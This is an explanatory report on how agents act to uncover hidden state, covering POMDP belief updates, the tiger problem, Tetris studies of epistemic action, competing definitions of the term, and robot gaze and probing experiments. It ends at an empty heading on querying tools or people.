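# How agents act to uncover the hidden state of their environment

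## Hidden state, beliefs, and limits on seeing and acting

An agent, whether a robot, a program or a person, often has to act without seeing everything that affects the outcome. A doctor treats an infection she cannot observe directly. A delivery robot stands in a corridor that looks like three others in the same building. Engineers and computer scientists call such settings partially observable. The hidden state is the set of facts about the environment that affect what happens next but that the agent does not currently observe. These facts may be hidden because the agent's sensors are poor or a wall blocks its view. A designer may also have deliberately removed them from the agent's observations, in which case they can also be called masked state.

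An agent can often act to learn more about the hidden state. A doctor can order a test, and a robot can drive to the next junction and look for a sign. These actions take time, cost money or carry risk, but they give the agent some control over what it will know.

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the standard mathematical treatment in 1965, and operations researchers developed it over the following decades. Many artificial intelligence researchers took it from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). The notation below comes from that paper.

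### The model

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has six parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in;
- A, the set of actions open to the agent;
- T(s, a, s′), the transition rule: the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a), the reward the agent can expect for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
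- O(s′, a, o), the observation rule: the probability that the agent receives observation o after it has taken action a and the world has landed in s′.

The first four parts alone make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a POMDP the state changes in the same way, but the agent receives only the observation o. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

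The observation rule depends on the agent's last action as well as the state. The same state can therefore yield different observations after different actions, and some actions yield nothing useful. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an observation rule that depends on the state alone. The mathematical difference is slight, since one can include the last action in the state and accept a larger set of states, but the shorter notation hides the link between acting and seeing.

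Ryabchenko and Mou (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, study a version that isolates this link. Each action a has a probability β(a) of revealing the resulting state in full; otherwise the agent sees nothing that step. If every action has β = 0.5, the agent waits two steps on average for an observation, and at β = 0.1 it waits ten. The gaps between observations therefore depend on the agent's own choices, whereas earlier work on delayed observations treated the delays as external.

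A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action. When some of the state is hidden, a policy that uses only the latest observation does badly, because it picks the same action in every place that looks the same. The agent needs some memory of what it has done and seen. Reward depends on states and actions, not on what the agent knows. Cooper and Velasquez (2026) point out in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* that, in a standard POMDP, information therefore has value only through its eventual effect on reward.

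### The belief and its update

The agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s, given everything the agent has done and observed. It could instead remember its whole history, but that history grows without end.

A single best guess would be shorter still and is sometimes enough, but it fails when the agent's degree of doubt should affect what it does. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine an office robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of a building, on either the fourth floor or the seventh. A best guess would pick one floor and discard the doubt that reading a sign would resolve. Once the agent has the full belief, no further detail about the past would improve its predictions or raise its expected reward, a property that statisticians call sufficiency. An optimal policy can therefore take the belief as its only input, and the agent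 splits into a part that updates the belief and a part that chooses actions from it.

The update has two steps. First the agent works out where its action is likely to have taken the world:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

Then it corrects this prediction in the light of the observation, by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation. It equals the sum of the numerators over all states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

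Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a row of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays where it is if it hits an end wall. It starts with a belief of one third in each of the three ordinary cells. When it moves east, the prediction step gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The agent does not see the goal, so the third figure drops to zero, and rescaling the others gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the last cell rises to 0.736. The agent reaches this belief by combining its own movements with just two observations, both that it is not at the goal.

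Both steps are necessary in general. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm mistakenly left out the prediction step, an omission that gives wrong beliefs whenever the state can change between observations.

Updating the belief can take a lot of computation when there are many states. Programs often approximate the update with a particle filter, which replaces the exact probabilities with a set of sampled states and gives more weight to samples that fit the latest observation. Finding the best policy is much harder than updating the belief, because there is a continuum of possible beliefs even when there are only two states.

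### The tiger problem

The field's usual teaching example is small enough to work by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and at the start each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, opening the door with the reward scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1. When the agent listens, the tiger stays where it is, and the agent hears it on the left or on the right. The side it hears is correct 85% of the time.

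Let b be the belief that the tiger is on the left, which starts at 0.5. Since listening moves nothing, the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left:

b′ = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

It listens again and hears the same:

b″ = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

If the second sound had come from the right, the two terms in the denominator would have been equal, and the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

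A sound from the left multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and a sound from the right divides them by the same number.

| Sounds heard | Odds, left to right | Belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| left | 5.7 to 1 | 0.85 |
| left, left | 32 to 1 | 0.97 |
| left, right | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| left, left, right | 5.7 to 1 | 0.85 |

The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other, not on their order or total number. The optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues computed for the endlessly repeated game is therefore short: starting from complete uncertainty, listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead grows to five, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. Whether each sound is worth the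 penalty of 1 for listening depends on the expected returns, which are calculated separately.

Opening a door produces one of the same two sounds as listening, but each then has probability 0.5 wherever the tiger is, so unlike listening, it gives the agent no information. Opening a door also restarts the game with the tiger placed at random, so the belief returns to 0.5.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey, uses this example because it is simple, but cautions that it lacks meaningful dynamics. A robot's environment usually changes while the robot is gathering information about it.

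A small experiment suggests that the form in which a language model agent holds its belief matters. Chattopadhayay and Halder ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on the tiger problem for 40 episodes. One version saw only the latest sound, and another kept a running belief in ordinary prose. Both opened a door on the first turn of every episode, and each was right 32 times. A third version, which received the exact Bayesian belief from a separate program at each step, listened 1.45 times per episode on average and was right 38 times. The evidence is thin because the confidence intervals for the returns overlap, and when they ran the third version for another 25 episodes, it was right 21 times, or 84%, only slightly above the 80% the other two had achieved.

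### Inferring the hidden state and acting to reveal it

An agent can infer hidden state from observations it would have received anyway, or it can act to get better ones. It often does both, but the two approaches have different requirements.

The benchmark tasks that Tao and colleagues collected include clear examples of tasks that an agent can solve with memory and inference alone, and of tasks in which it must also act to get information. In some simulated walking tasks, the designer hides the positions of the body's joints and shows the agent only their velocities. The agent receives the velocities without doing anything special, and has to infer the positions by adding them up over time. In the T-Maze, the agent learns at the start of a corridor whether the reward lies up or down at the far end, and only has to remember this until it arrives. In RockSample, the agent moves about a grid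 of rocks, some good and some worthless, and must collect the good ones. It has a sensor that it can point at a rock, but the sensor is less reliable at greater distance. The agent can't use memory to judge a rock it has never tested, so it has to choose which rocks to test and whether to go closer first.

*Battleship*, the board game, sits between them. Every shot is an attempt to sink a ship and also a question about one square.

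*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) similarly distinguishes reactive sensing, in which the agent's decisions follow from whatever data come in, from active information gathering, in which the agent plans its actions to get more useful data. The distinction matters to designers who want to control what an agent knows. If the agent only draws inferences, they can inspect its observations and work out what follows from them. An agent that acts to find things out partly determines what it observes, so designers also have to consider how it could change those observations.

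### Information limits and action limits

One of the two ways designers restrict agents is an information limit, which restricts what the agent's observations contain, such as by blanking out a region of a camera feed. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices* (2019) reports that the European Data Protection Board's 2019 draft guidelines on video surveillance favour systems that can mask or scramble areas irrelevant to the surveillance.

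An action limit restricts which actions an agent may take, or how strongly or how often it may act. For example, a robot arm may have a cap on its force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, limits the force and pressure allowed when a robot hits a person, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, a guide from the sensor maker SICK.

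In the POMDP, limits on actions and information seem to apply to separate parts of the model. An action limit replaces the set A with a smaller set. An information limit replaces each observation o with a censored version f(o), where f removes the part that the designer wants to withhold. A safety engineer might choose the permitted actions while a privacy officer separately chooses f.

The observation function O(s′, a, o) depends on the action a, so removing an action also removes every observation that only that action could produce. In the tiger problem, a ban on listening keeps the agent's belief at 0.5 for ever. Ryabchenko and Mou's clinical example has the same structure. Invasive tests give accurate information about a patient but carry risks, while gentler tests are safer but reveal less. A hospital that restricts invasive tests for safety therefore also limits what its doctors can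 learn about their patients.

The influence also runs the other way. Chattopadhayay and Halder tested a version of their tiger agent that never used the sounds to update its belief. It kept listening, about 19 times per episode on average, and in 23 of 25 episodes it ran out of time without opening a door, although it was allowed to open one.

A mask may also fail to hide part of the scene from an agent that can move. If the mask blanks a fixed patch of the image and the agent can turn the camera, the agent can see what was behind the patch.

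An agent can have separate actions for measuring and for everything else and still change the world by measuring it. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the agent first decides at each step whether to measure the hidden part of the state, then chooses a control action. Measuring can alter the state being measured, so a rule for when to measure also partly determines what happens to the world.

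A designer can set the limits on actions and observations separately if one person can choose the permitted actions and another can choose what the observations contain, without consulting each other, and both limits still achieve their purpose. This is sometimes possible, since control engineers know of problems in which estimating the state and choosing the action can be handled separately. The remaining question is which features of a problem allow it.

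## What makes an action epistemic

The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio introduced the term "epistemic action" in a study of people playing the video game Tetris. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action* (1994), they call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the agent closer to a physical goal. An epistemic action is a physical action whose main function is to improve the agent's thinking, by reducing the memory a problem takes up, the number of mental steps or the chance of a mistake. Tetris seemed an unlikely place to find such actions because players have very little time and every move takes a piece either nearer to its final position or further away.

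### Extra moves in Tetris

In Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time down a screen 10 squares wide and 30 high. The player can rotate a shape by a quarter turn, shift it left or right, or drop it to the bottom, and scores by filling rows. Kirsh and Maglio recorded the timing of every keystroke. They compared the players with a model in which a player recognizes the shape, then decides where to put it, and only then starts to move it.

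Someone who played like this would rotate a shape with four distinct orientations 1.5 times on average, because it appears in a random orientation and is about equally likely to end up in any of the four. The players rotated every kind of shape more than the model predicts. They also started too early. Rotations became frequent 400 to 600 milliseconds after a shape appeared, and a few came within the first 100, before the whole shape was on the screen.

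At medium speed a shape can take half a second to emerge from the top edge, and rotating it brings the hidden part into view 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner. Players made these early rotations more often when the visible part and its column were consistent with more than one shape. When the column was enough to identify the shape, they rotated it no more often than a shape whose visible part was unambiguous, although none of the players interviewed had noticed that shapes start in different columns. The extra rotation of ambiguous shapes is the study's best evidence that players rotate to identify a shape, since a player who only wanted a head start on placing it would have no reason to rotate ambiguous shapes more often.

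Other moves saved mental work. A player can turn a shape with a key in as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas Kirsh and Maglio estimate, from a pilot test with three players, that imagining the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Before about 1% of drops, the player moved the shape to the side wall and back, apparently to count off the columns. These drops started 19 to 20 squares up on average, compared with 13 to 16 for ordinary drops, and the column is harder to judge from higher up. Moving to the wall takes the shape away from its target, so it is hard to explain as a pragmatic move.

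Maglio and Kirsh (1996), in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, found that practice led to more seemingly wasted moves rather than fewer. They followed two beginners for about 20 hours of play each and counted a rotation as extra if it lay off the shortest path to the shape's final position. One player, LA, made extra rotations with 4% of shapes as a beginner, 5% at an intermediate level and 7% as an expert, all at the same slow game speed. The extra rotations clustered on certain shapes, which suggests they were not slips of the finger, since slips should affect all shapes alike. They were also no more common on boards where LA might have mistaken a shape for its mirror image.

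The extra rotations tended to happen when a shape had reached its eventual orientation early, about 0.7 seconds after appearing instead of the usual 1.1. Maglio and Kirsh conclude that LA was still deciding and turned the shape to help himself decide. The timing would also fit a player who acted on a first guess, tried another and returned to the first. The published figures for undone moves also come from one person.

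Maglio, Wenger and Copeland (2003), in *The Benefits of Epistemic Action Outweigh the Costs*, measured whether an extra view is worth the time it takes. Fifteen students watched a quick sequence of falling shapes and then judged whether a test shape would fit the board below it. They answered in 528 milliseconds on average if they had seen a preview of the shape or the board, and in 673 if they had not. The researchers also estimated how likely someone who had not yet answered was to do so in the next instant:

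h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density of answering at time t, and S(t) is the probability of not having answered by then. A preview raised this rate by 37.8%. The researchers compared the benefit with the time needed for two unexpected keypresses, one to rotate and one to undo the rotation, as a percentage of trial length. The benefit was larger at every delay they tested.

This makes Kirsh and Maglio's explanation more plausible without confirming it. The experimenters supplied the previews, so the students never had to decide whether to rotate. It is also unclear how to weigh a rise in the rate of answering against a percentage of trial time.

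### Easier thinking or new evidence

A Tetris player who turns a half-visible shape reveals something new on the screen. Turning a fully visible shape only spares the player from imagining the turn, because the screen already shows everything needed to place the shape. A computer with unlimited processing power would benefit from turning the half-visible shape but not the fully visible one.

"Epistemic action" has two meanings. In the computational sense, it is an action that makes it easier for an agent to use information it already has. In the evidential sense, it is an action that produces an observation that depends on the hidden state, and so could change the belief of an agent that reasons perfectly. Kirsh and Maglio include both senses. One of their examples, scouting unfamiliar terrain for a campsite, is evidential, but most of their Tetris analysis concerns computation. The POMDP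 literature uses the evidential sense, as does the rest of this report.

POMDP theory can barely represent the computational sense because it assumes that the agent updates its belief exactly and without effort. Kirsh and Maglio point out that in classical decision theory, one can calculate the value of a piece of information without knowing how the agent reasons, whereas the value of a Tetris rotation that saves mental effort depends on what the player is trying to work out at that moment.

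Both kinds of action matter for agents built on language models. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes three ways such an agent can prepare for a decision. It can acquire missing evidence, for example by searching or asking a question. It can transform evidence it already has, for example by breaking a total into its parts. Or it can probe a system to produce evidence that does not yet exist, as when an agent in a simulated laboratory builds a circuit to test whether a material conducts electricity. Acquiring and probing are epistemic in the evidential sense, while transforming is usually epistemic only in the computational sense.

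### Three candidate definitions

One definition treats epistemic actions as a distinct type, sensing actions, which return an observation and leave the world unchanged. *E-PDDL* (2021), which concerns a standard language for planning problems about knowledge, classifies actions in this way. Opening a box changes the world, peeking into it refines the agent's own beliefs, and announcing what is inside changes the beliefs of others. Saad (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, objects that the standard POMDP treats all actions alike. He rewrites it so that ordinary actions follow the transition rule and sensing actions follow the observation rule. In his version of the tiger problem, listening is a sensing action and opening a door is an ordinary one.

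This definition is convenient for a designer, who can label each permitted action in turn. But it assumes that no action both changes the environment and reveals information about it. Draper, Hanks and Weld, in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (2013), instead model an action's effects separately from the report it returns. A planner can then distinguish making something true from finding out whether it is true.

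A second definition is based on an action's effect. An action is epistemic if the agent can expect the resulting observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state. The expected reduction is the information gain. In the tiger problem, an agent that starts at even odds has 1 bit of uncertainty. Hearing one sound that is 85% reliable reduces this to about 0.61 bits, a gain of 0.39 bits.

The last candidate definition is based on the agent's reason for acting. An action is epistemic if the agent chooses it but would not choose it if the resulting observation were withheld. Wilutzky (2015) makes a similar point in *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions*: an epistemic action may change the environment, but the change is not its goal.

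These definitions disagree on some ordinary cases.

| Case | By type | By effect | By reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a light to find the keys | no | yes | yes |
| Shaking a fragile box to guess what is inside | no | yes, but it may add new uncertainty | yes |
| Walking to the shop and noticing the weather | no | yes | no |
| Checking a fact already known | yes | no | depends on the agent |

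Switching on a light changes the state of the lamp, so the definition by type excludes it even if the agent only wants to look around. The definition is also hard to apply when the agent shakes the box to find out what is inside. A shake may ruin a vase but leave a book unharmed, so the agent would have to know the contents before it could classify the action.

The box example also raises a problem for the definition by effect. Suppose the box is equally likely to hold a book or an intact vase. Shaking it always reveals which, but breaks a vase half the time, and the sound does not reveal whether the vase has broken. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After shaking, it has none if the box holds a book, and 1 bit about whether the vase is intact if the box holds a vase. Its uncertainty therefore falls only to 0.5 bits on average, even though the sound has settled the original question.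 An agent that already knew the box held a vase would only become less certain by shaking it.

The sound's contribution is the difference in uncertainty between the prediction for a shake nobody hears and the belief after hearing the sound. The prediction contains 1.5 bits of uncertainty, so the sound provides 1 bit. This comparison also excludes actions that reduce uncertainty without revealing anything. For example, after pressing a reset button, an agent may know exactly what state a machine is in because it put the machine in that state.

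The definition by effect is too broad. Nearly every action in a partially observable world reveals something, so nearly every action would be epistemic, including the walk to the shop. Under the definition by reason, the walk does not count, because the shopper would have taken it even if it revealed nothing.

Checking a known fact is a sensing action with no information gain, so an agent with exact beliefs has no reason to do it. A person who goes back to check that the stove is off would not bother if blindfolded, because their reason for going is to see the stove. Judged by that reason, the check is epistemic, probably because the person is less sure than the word "known" implies.

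If an agent plans optimally from exact beliefs, any action that is epistemic by reason must provide information, either immediately or later, because an observation that can't change the agent's beliefs can't improve its decisions. But an action can provide information without being epistemic by reason, as in the weather example. The definition by reason is therefore the best of the three for explaining an agent's choices, though it is harder to apply because it requires knowing what the agent would have done otherwise.

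### Loader's objection

Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, argues that the epistemic and pragmatic categories overlap so much that the distinction is flawed. He suggests that, on one analysis, they are not both types of action in the same sense, and "pragmatic action" may not name a type of action at all. He also warns that the term "epistemic action" stops being useful if it covers too much.

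Neth and Müller (2008), in *Thinking by Doing and Doing by Thinking*, ask why turning a Tetris shape in order to recognize it should not count as pragmatic, since it is a physical change that achieves a goal. They answer that one can classify an action only relative to a particular agent and goal. The same keypress rotates a shape, helps to complete a row, raises the score and, for a student in an experiment, helps to earn course credit. Neth and Müller treat the choice among these goals as a tool of analysis, not as something an observer can get right or wrong.

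One reply is to stop sorting actions into two types and instead divide the value of each action into two contributions. Kirsh and Maglio had already accepted that one rotation can serve both purposes, and they suggested that planners give every action both a physical and an informational payoff. Active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, makes this division explicit. In the version in *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025), the agent prefers actions with a low value of

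G(a) = −E[ln p\*(o′)] − I(s′; o′ | a)

The first term is low when the agent expects the observations it prefers, which have a high probability under p\*. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is the mutual information between the future state and the future observation. An action can score well on either term or both.

A standard POMDP has no separate bonus for information, but one can still divide an action's value into the return the agent would expect from taking the action and learning nothing, and the additional return from being able to use the observation. This additional return is close to zero for the walk to the shop, but it is almost the whole value of a blood test.

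With this reply, we concede much of what Loader says about types, but we can still divide an action's value into epistemic and pragmatic parts. Neth and Müller's point also holds, though a POMDP fixes the agent and the reward in advance, so we divide the value relative to only one goal. If a designer adds a reward for discovery itself, learning becomes part of the goal and the division changes.

A sequence of actions may also have epistemic value. *Action perception as hypothesis testing* (2017) describes simulated agents that do not know where in a maze the reward is. They look for a cue first and then go to the reward. The route as a whole has both epistemic and pragmatic value, though the agent may learn nothing until it reaches the cue.

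### Withholding the observation

People can often tell why someone else is acting. A person may shake a container to mix its contents or to find out what it holds. In the four experiments reported in *Learning looks different from doing*, untrained observers inferred which of these two kinds of purpose another person's action had. Software agents give fewer clues to their purpose. A search query may look the same whether the agent needs the answer or always searches at that point. Liu and colleagues warn that purpose "is not visible in an action's surface form".

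Defining epistemic actions by the agent's reason for choosing them suggests a test. The experimenter copies the environment and changes one action so that its signal carries no information, keeping its penalty and physical effects the same. If the agent stops choosing that action in the copy, it was choosing the action for the observation.

The agent has to know about the change in advance. A policy chooses an action before the observation arrives, so a fixed policy moved into the altered environment without warning takes the action the first time as before. After that it may take the action even more often, because it still has the uncertainty that the observation would have removed, like the tiger agent that never updated its belief and kept listening. The experimenter therefore has to compute a new plan for the altered environment, retrain the policy there or, with a language model, tell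 it that the tool will return nothing.

The experimenter also has to withhold all the information the action provides, including what arrives in later observations. Blanking only the first observation after the flick of a light switch would not stop an agent from turning on the light, because it would see the room a moment later. In RockSample, walking towards a rock reveals nothing by itself but makes the next sensor reading more reliable, so the test also has to remove the improvement in later readings.

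Even then, listening in the tiger problem would not be epistemic on a strict reading of the test, although most people would call it that. An optimal agent that loses 1 point each time it listens would still listen if the sounds carried no information, because its only alternative is to open a door, which at even odds loses 45 points on average.

One solution is to give the agent a free option to wait. It would then wait if the sounds were uninformative, but still listen if they were the usual ones. This is because it takes about 2.7 listens for one side to lead by two, and opening a door at that point earns about 6.7 points on average. The other solution is to measure how much the action's value falls when the observation is withheld. This also detects information that adds to an action's value without determining the agent's choice.

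Habitual actions are harder to classify. Kirsh and Maglio note that players may store epistemic routines and run them automatically, and Maglio and colleagues suspect that Tetris experts have done so. A trained policy can do the same. If looking left at every junction was usually useful in training, a neural network may keep looking left even where it could see only a blank wall. When such a policy is tested, the action appears not to be epistemic, although it became a habit because it used to provide information.

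Retraining from scratch helps show whether a policy looks left to gain information. If a new policy trained without the observation never starts to look left, the original habit probably developed because of the information it provided. If the new policy looks left anyway, the movement has some other benefit, or training has failed to remove it. Training runs vary by chance, so the experimenter needs several with the observation and several without it.

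A simpler check is to withhold the observation from the trained policy, without retraining it, and see whether its later choices get worse. This shows whether the policy uses the observation, but not why it acted. Whatever replaces the observation can also distort the result. A policy that has never encountered a blank observation may behave oddly for that reason alone, and a normal-looking observation drawn at random will lead it to act on false information.

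Liu and colleagues propose removing the epistemic actions while keeping the task, the underlying model and the pragmatic actions the same. This works for a web search that only returns text. It doesn't work for an action that is both epistemic and pragmatic, because removing it also removes its physical effect. They also propose giving an agent the action it needs in one condition and, in another, making the same action available without telling the agent when to use it. An agent that succeeds only in the first condition can use the evidence but has not recognized the need for it.

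## Moving a sensor, probing an object, querying a tool, waiting

Epistemic actions differ in how much they change besides the agent's belief, and this affects how a designer can restrict them. In most of the cases researchers have studied, the agent moves a sensor, probes an object, queries a tool or a person, or waits.

### Moving a sensor

In a POMDP, the position and direction of a sensor are part of the state. When an agent turns its camera, the room stays the same, but the next observation depends on a different part of it. Robotics researchers usually trace this idea to Ruzena Bajcsy's paper *Active perception* (1988). In active perception, the agent decides where to point its sensor while it works, instead of using a position that an engineer fixed in advance, as in passive perception.

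In *LEAP*, Gökbakan, Caron and Souères (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to decide where to look as well as where to walk. The robot has to cross a 16-by-10-metre course of pits and narrow bridges to find a goal whose location it isn't given. It carries one depth camera, which it can swing 85° to either side and tilt 60° up or down. Ten times a second, the policy sets the robot's forward speed and turning rate and the camera's pan and tilt speeds. The robot can't step sideways, so it has to aim the camera to look away from its direction of travel.

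The camera takes about 3.3 seconds to swing from one side to the other, and in that time a robot at top speed would walk almost 5 metres. The robot also loses sight of whatever the camera was pointing at before, so it keeps a map of the ground around it. For each cell, the map records the estimated height, the uncertainty of that estimate and whether the camera has seen the goal there. The evidence in the map fades over time. The detailed part, a 3.2-metre square around the robot, loses half its evidence in about a second, so the robot has to look again at ground it is about to cross.

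The reward contains no term for looking. The robot earns reward for progress towards the goal, loses 2.5 if it falls, and pays a small penalty for each step. Progress over a whole run adds up to

(φ(x₀) − φ(x_T)) / φ(x₀\*)

Here φ(x) is the minimum cost of a safe path from x to the goal, x₀ and x_T are the robot's start and end positions, and x₀\* is the standard starting point for that course. The total depends only on where the run starts and ends. A robot that walks to the edge of a pit, looks in and walks back makes no net progress and is penalized only for the time. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if it helps the robot get further later on.

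Gökbakan and colleagues compared this robot with three others on courses that none of them had seen in training. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Camera | Pillars | Islands | Average over five terrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, facing forward | 97.7% | 5.8% | 34.5% |
| Scripted sweep | 75.0% | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Learned aiming | 98.8% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| Learned aiming, true map supplied | 99.5% | 94.9% | 97.3% |

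On the pillars terrain, the obstacles are at camera height, so a fixed camera works nearly as well as one the robot can aim. The scripted sweep does worse there than a fixed camera because it keeps turning the camera away from the obstacles ahead. On the islands terrain, the robot has to find narrow crossings that lie below the view of a level camera, and it hardly ever finds them if its camera can't look down.

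The robot with the true map is the best evidence that the others look in order to learn. It could also aim its camera, but during training the camera drifted to one corner of its range and stayed there. Moving the camera carried no penalty in either version, so the robot did not stop looking to save effort. Supplying the map works like the previous section's test of withholding the observation, because in both cases looking provides no new information.

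With the learned gaze, the robot ran out of time in 7.7% of runs that started close to the goal, compared with 0.3% of runs that started far away. Gökbakan and colleagues explain that most training runs started far away, so the robot got into the habit of surveying the terrain first and rarely practised the steep upward look that a nearby goal can require. All of these results come from simulation. In a more realistic simulator, where the robot has a full body and can trip, it reached the goal in 92% of runs with the learned gaze and 79% with the sweep.

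*EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026) tested learned gaze on real robot arms. A fixed stereo camera records the whole table, and software uses its images to simulate the view of two eyes converging on one point, with the most detail at the centre. One policy chooses which object to look at, and a second, trained to copy human demonstrations, moves the grippers. The gaze policy earns more reward the better the gripper policy predicts the demonstrator's next movements from the view it receives. This training loop comes from the earlier *Eye, Robot* (2025).

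The usual alternative is to mount extra cameras on the robot's wrists. When the wrist cameras had a clear view, the two designs performed similarly, with success rates of 69% for learned gaze and 64% for wrist cameras. When objects in the grippers blocked the wrist cameras, learned gaze succeeded in 48% of trials and wrist cameras in 22%. Gaze does not account for all of this success, since Hari and colleagues also describe the arm's movements relative to the point of gaze, which raised success by 20% in their simulated tasks.

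Whether this kind of looking is epistemic in the evidential sense depends on what counts as the agent. The camera has already recorded the whole table, so the system as a whole is only selecting from data it has. But the gripper policy receives only the selected view, so each look gives it new evidence. Whether an information limit restricts the agent depends on the same choice, because blurring the selected view limits what the gripper policy receives but leaves the full image in the system.

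An agent with a sensor fixed to its body can move the sensor by walking. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests nine language models on steering through a grid of 19 by 21 squares, drawn in text. Each step uncovers the five-by-five block of squares around the agent. The models had no training for this task, only a prompt. Those built for multi-step reasoning reached the goal in all three layouts, but their routes were longer than the shortest possible ones, which took 24 to 26 moves. One layout has shallow bays off the main corridor, and a model that steps in to check each of them wastes moves. Some models also tended to go up or right regardless of the map, and got stuck in loops. Because each move can reveal new squares, forbidding the agent to enter a square may also hide the squares around it.

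### Probing an object

A camera can't show how much a closed box weighs. *PhysCaP* (2026) reports that models that interpret images cannot reliably infer hidden physical properties from vision alone, so its robot measures mass and stiffness by handling the object. Roboticists call this interactive perception, which Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan (2026) describe in *Zero-shot Interactive Perception* as extracting hidden information by physically interacting with objects and altering the state of the environment.

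Probing an object has physical effects as well as providing information. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) gives two examples: pushing an object can reveal whether it is movable but also shift it, and lifting a bottle can reveal whether it is empty but also change the robot's grip. Planning systems often assume that gathering information does not change the physical world. A robot that planned on this assumption would push a box to see if it moves, then reach for it in its original position.

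Sometimes the probe is a first attempt at the task. One test in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) uses a door that opens either by pushing or by pulling, depending on a lock the robot cannot see. If the robot pushes and the door stays shut, it has lost only a little time and learned that it should pull.

Another test from the same work is less forgiving. The robot has to slide a block so that it stops on a line, and the friction varies from trial to trial. A block released at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the line is at distance D and the robot estimates the friction as μ̂, it chooses the speed that would be right for μ̂, and the block travels

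D · μ̂ / μ

If the estimate is 10% too high, the block goes 10% too far. If the robot can't retrieve the block, it needs a good estimate before it makes the real push.

Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025), in *Poke and Strike*, trained a robot for this situation. A robot arm has to strike a puck into a goal beyond its reach, and gets only one try. Before it strikes, it can poke the puck to learn its physical properties. The training has four stages:

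1. In simulation, a striking policy learns the task with the puck's true properties as an input.
2. The researchers give this policy wrong values for one property at a time and record how its success rate falls. This gives a tolerance for each property, which is the largest error that keeps success above a chosen share of the best rate.
3. A poking policy learns to move the puck in informative ways. It earns a reward when a neural network's estimates of all the properties are within tolerance, and a penalty for leaving the workspace. The network learns at the same time, from the pokes that the policy is currently making.
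4. On a real puck the true error is unknown, so the robot relies on several copies of the network. It combines the uncertainty that each copy reports with the disagreement between them, and strikes once the total falls below a threshold taken from earlier successful trials.

The robot succeeded in 90% of strikes and poked for less than 1.2 seconds on average. The other methods that Aoyama and colleagues tried either succeeded at most 40% of the time or had to be retrained in a simulator for each new object. They also showed that a real robot arm could identify a puck's properties and adjust its strike.

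Stage two makes the robot spend its effort on the properties that matter for the task. If a small error in the friction estimate would ruin a strike, the tolerance for friction is tight and the robot has to keep poking until its estimate is accurate enough. The method assumes that errors in different properties do not interact, but they may. A robot that overestimates both friction and mass could hit the puck much too hard even if each error alone would be harmless.

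Each poke also moves the puck. This is manageable because the robot can see the puck's new position, and the method assumes that the puck's friction stays constant. The striking policy was trained from varied starting positions so that it could strike the puck from wherever the pokes left it, and the penalty for leaving the workspace keeps the task possible. The same approach would not work for testing a pear's ripeness by squeezing it, because each squeeze softens the pear a little and so changes the property being measured.

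A cap on force also limits what a robot can find out by pushing. A 2-kilogram box on a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.5 starts to slide at about 10 newtons. A robot limited to 5 newtons cannot tell by pushing whether this box is loose or bolted down.

### Querying a tool or a person

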